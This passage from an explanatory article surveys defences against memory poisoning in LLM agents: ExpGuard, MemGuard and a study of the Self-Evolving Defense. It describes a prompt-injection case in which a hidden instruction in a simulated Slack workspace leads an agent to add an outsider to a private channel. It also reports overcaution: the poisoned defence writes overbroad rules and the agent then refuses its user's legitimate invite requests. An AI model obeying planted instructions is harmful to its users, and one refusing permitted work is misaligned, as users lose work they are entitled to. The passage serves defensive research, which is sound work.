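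ExpGuard checks each lesson when the agent retrieves it for a task. It builds a graph connecting the lesson to the past actions that produced it, their results, the files they touched and the current task. A trained model then predicts the risk that the lesson will help an attack succeed and the risk that it will make the legitimate task fail. If the larger risk exceeds a threshold, a language model rewrites the lesson and ExpGuard assesses it again. After a set number of failed rewrites, ExpGuard leaves the lesson out of the agent's input.

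The training data come from a procedure that resembles the blocked-path test. The researchers saved the state of a task just before the agent used a lesson, then ran the task twice from that point, once with the original lesson and once with its instructions neutralised. They labelled the lesson an attack risk if an attack succeeded only with the original version, and a risk to the task if the task succeeded only with the neutralised version.

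Researchers tested ExpGuard against three kinds of poisoning, including an adaptation of MemoryGraft, on three benchmarks. Attacks succeeded in 45% to 72% of runs without a defence and in 9% to 27% with ExpGuard. The completion rate for legitimate tasks rose from 19–44% to 60–71%. ExpGuard beat A-MemGuard on both measures in all nine combinations of attack and benchmark, though sometimes narrowly. In one MemoryGraft test, attacks succeeded in 8.8% of runs with ExpGuard and 10.9% with A-MemGuard.

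Chen and colleagues separately tested how well the model recognised risky lessons. When they let it flag 10% of the safe lessons, it caught 69% to 76% of the risky ones. Only about 7% to 16% of the lessons were risky, so between a third and three-fifths of its flags would be correct. By the precision formula, acting on such flags makes sense only if a false alarm does little harm. Rewriting a good lesson usually does less harm than discarding it, which may be why ExpGuard can tolerate so many false alarms.

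Withholding lessons, by contrast, could sharply reduce task completion. With the threshold set to zero, ExpGuard withheld every lesson and no attack succeeded, but the agents completed only 11% to 13% of their tasks. With a threshold of 0.99, attacks succeeded 57% to 69% of the time. Task completion peaked at thresholds between 0.076 and 0.093, depending on the benchmark, so an operator would have to find a suitable value for each kind of work.

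ExpGuard added an average of 9.7 seconds and about 1,600 tokens per task, not counting the paired runs for training. It covers only lessons the agent explicitly retrieves, not memory the software automatically places in every session.

Its graph could also help with the problem of descendants, because each lesson links to the actions that support it. An operator who discovered a bad action could follow those links in reverse to find every lesson derived from it. Chen and colleagues use the links only to assess lessons one at a time. They found that scrambling the graph's connections made the risk predictions noticeably worse.

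### Scores that stay with the record

*MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that, like ExpGuard, is meant to keep bad experience from misleading an agent. It is unrelated to A-MemGuard, despite the similar name. After each task, a language model acting as verifier scores whether the agent completed the task, whether the evidence supports its account, whether its actions were valid and whether the lesson would apply elsewhere. A lesson becomes active only if its score is at least 0.70 and the verifier's confidence is at least 0.60. The system rejects other lessons, holds them as provisional or stores them as warnings.

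The scores stay attached to the record and affect how the system later ranks and merges it, resolves its conflicts with other records and decides when to archive it. In all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, MemGuard did better than a simpler version that used the verifier only once, to decide what to save. The advantage varied widely. On WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, it was 6.4 percentage points with Qwen-3.5-Plus and 1.3 points with Gemini-3.1-Pro. MemGuard's gains over ReasoningBank, a memory system without such a verifier, ranged from 2.4 to 7.9 points.

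These tests involved ordinary mistakes, not attacks. The verifier agreed with the researchers in 83% to 86% of the cases they checked by hand. In a separate audit, the later stages of MemGuard kept 38 of 60 wrongly accepted lessons from becoming active. When the researchers corrupted 30% of the verifier's labels in a simulation, MemGuard lost 0.3 to 2.6 fewer points than the simpler version did.

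Simulated noise of this kind is easier to correct than the errors of a feedback loop, which all favour the same belief. Wang and colleagues caution that MemGuard offers no guarantee against systematic or adversarial mistakes by the verifier. When two lessons conflict, MemGuard considers their scores, their age and how often the agent has used them. The purchasing agent's notes would rate well on all three, for the same reason that they would resist fading in DREAM.

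MemGuard added 5 to 15 seconds and 1,000 to 2,500 tokens per task compared with an agent without memory. It still had less overhead than ReasoningBank because its agents needed fewer steps.

### A defence that learns the wrong lesson

An attacker can also poison the memory of a defence that learns from experience. Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, studied SED (Self-Evolving Defense), which writes security rules from attacks it has observed. A judge reviews the agent's actions, and if it finds harm, a language model writes a rule for future tasks.

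In the experiment, an agent in a simulated Slack workspace read a hidden instruction to add an outsider to a private channel and obeyed it. SED correctly identified the attack, but it often wrote a rule that classified any membership change as dangerous, instead of only changes prompted by untrusted content. The agent then refused its user's real requests to invite people or add them to channels.

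The researchers ran five legitimate membership tasks in each of ten repetitions. The agent completed all 50 without the poisoned episode but only 18 after a single episode, and it refused at least one task in every repetition. In a second batch, it completed 26 of 50. The episode did not affect unrelated tasks. The original attack failed in all 60 further attempts, so the defence scored perfectly on the usual measure of attack success.

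The damage persisted but did not reinforce itself. Further poisoned episodes did not broaden the rule, and after a period of normal use the agent again completed 60% to 65% of the legitimate tasks, although the rule stayed in memory. A loop is still conceivable, because when the agent refuses a request, it creates no record of a harmless membership change that could contradict the rule.

The attack works only if the agent obeys the hidden instruction. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 resisted it, so SED had nothing to learn from. Noor and Jiang also found that SED's judge sometimes mistook legitimate actions, such as adding a colleague, for harmful ones. SED can then write a restrictive rule even when there is no attacker, but the researchers did not measure how often this happens.

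They tried two remedies. The first gave the rule-writing model a similar but legitimate case alongside the attack. The second tested each new rule before SED saved it. A model invented eight legitimate requests of the same kind, and if the rule looked likely to block them, SED had up to two attempts to narrow it.

| Defence | Legitimate tasks completed, Nemotron | Legitimate tasks completed, gpt-oss-120b |
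|---|---|---|
| SED after poisoning | 52% | 44% |
| With a legitimate counterexample | 82% | 72% |
| With a test for breadth | 88% | 60% |
| SED without the poisoned episode | 100% | 100% |

Both remedies kept the original attack blocked, and neither outperformed the other on both models. Some refusals persisted even when the rule correctly exempted the user's own requests, because the agent applied the rule too cautiously. An operator would therefore have to test how the agent behaves with the rule in place, as well as the rule's wording.

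### Which link each remedy cuts

A feedback loop needs every one of its steps, so in principle blocking any step stops it. The remedies differ in which step they block and in their drawbacks.

| Link | Remedies | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing: the agent saves a new record | Checks before saving, as in MemGuard; Anti-Persistence, which discards its guidance after each task | Loses useful lessons if the check is wrong; MemGuard adds 5 to 15 seconds per task |
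| Trust: the agent relies on the record | LUCID; limits on how far each source can count | Good records lose influence, including true corrections from weak sources |
| Retrieval: the record reaches the model's input | DREAM; ExpGuard; selective deletion; removal of descendants | Loses memories that would have helped; ExpGuard adds about 10 seconds per task |
| Action: the agent acts on the belief | Permission checks tied to provenance; trading limits; security rules such as SED's | Blocks legitimate work, in the worst SED batch 64% of one kind of task |
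| Independent evidence: something can contradict the belief | Outside records; trial orders | Money and delay, and the risk that the trial goes badly |

Checks before saving and permission checks would probably both fail for the purchasing agent, because its orders succeed and are allowed. Limits on trust would work if its notes inherited the web page's low trust level. Removing the notes' false reasons would also work, but only if the operator had found the original poisoned information and could trace what followed from it.

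Most of these remedies weaken the false belief without providing any information about B. Memory systems that store several possible explanations, such as BeliefMem, at least give the agent a reason to look for that information. A more dependable method is to have the ordering software place a small trial order with B at fixed intervals, whatever the agent's notes contain. If each trial covers a tenth of the month's packaging, a late delivery would put only that tenth at risk.

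The value of a trial depends on how well the operator has repaired the memory. In the invented figures used throughout, if the operator has deleted only the planted note, one on-time delivery lowers the agent's suspicion from 75% to 50%. If the operator has also removed the false reasons from the agent's own notes, the same delivery lowers it from 10% to about 4%.
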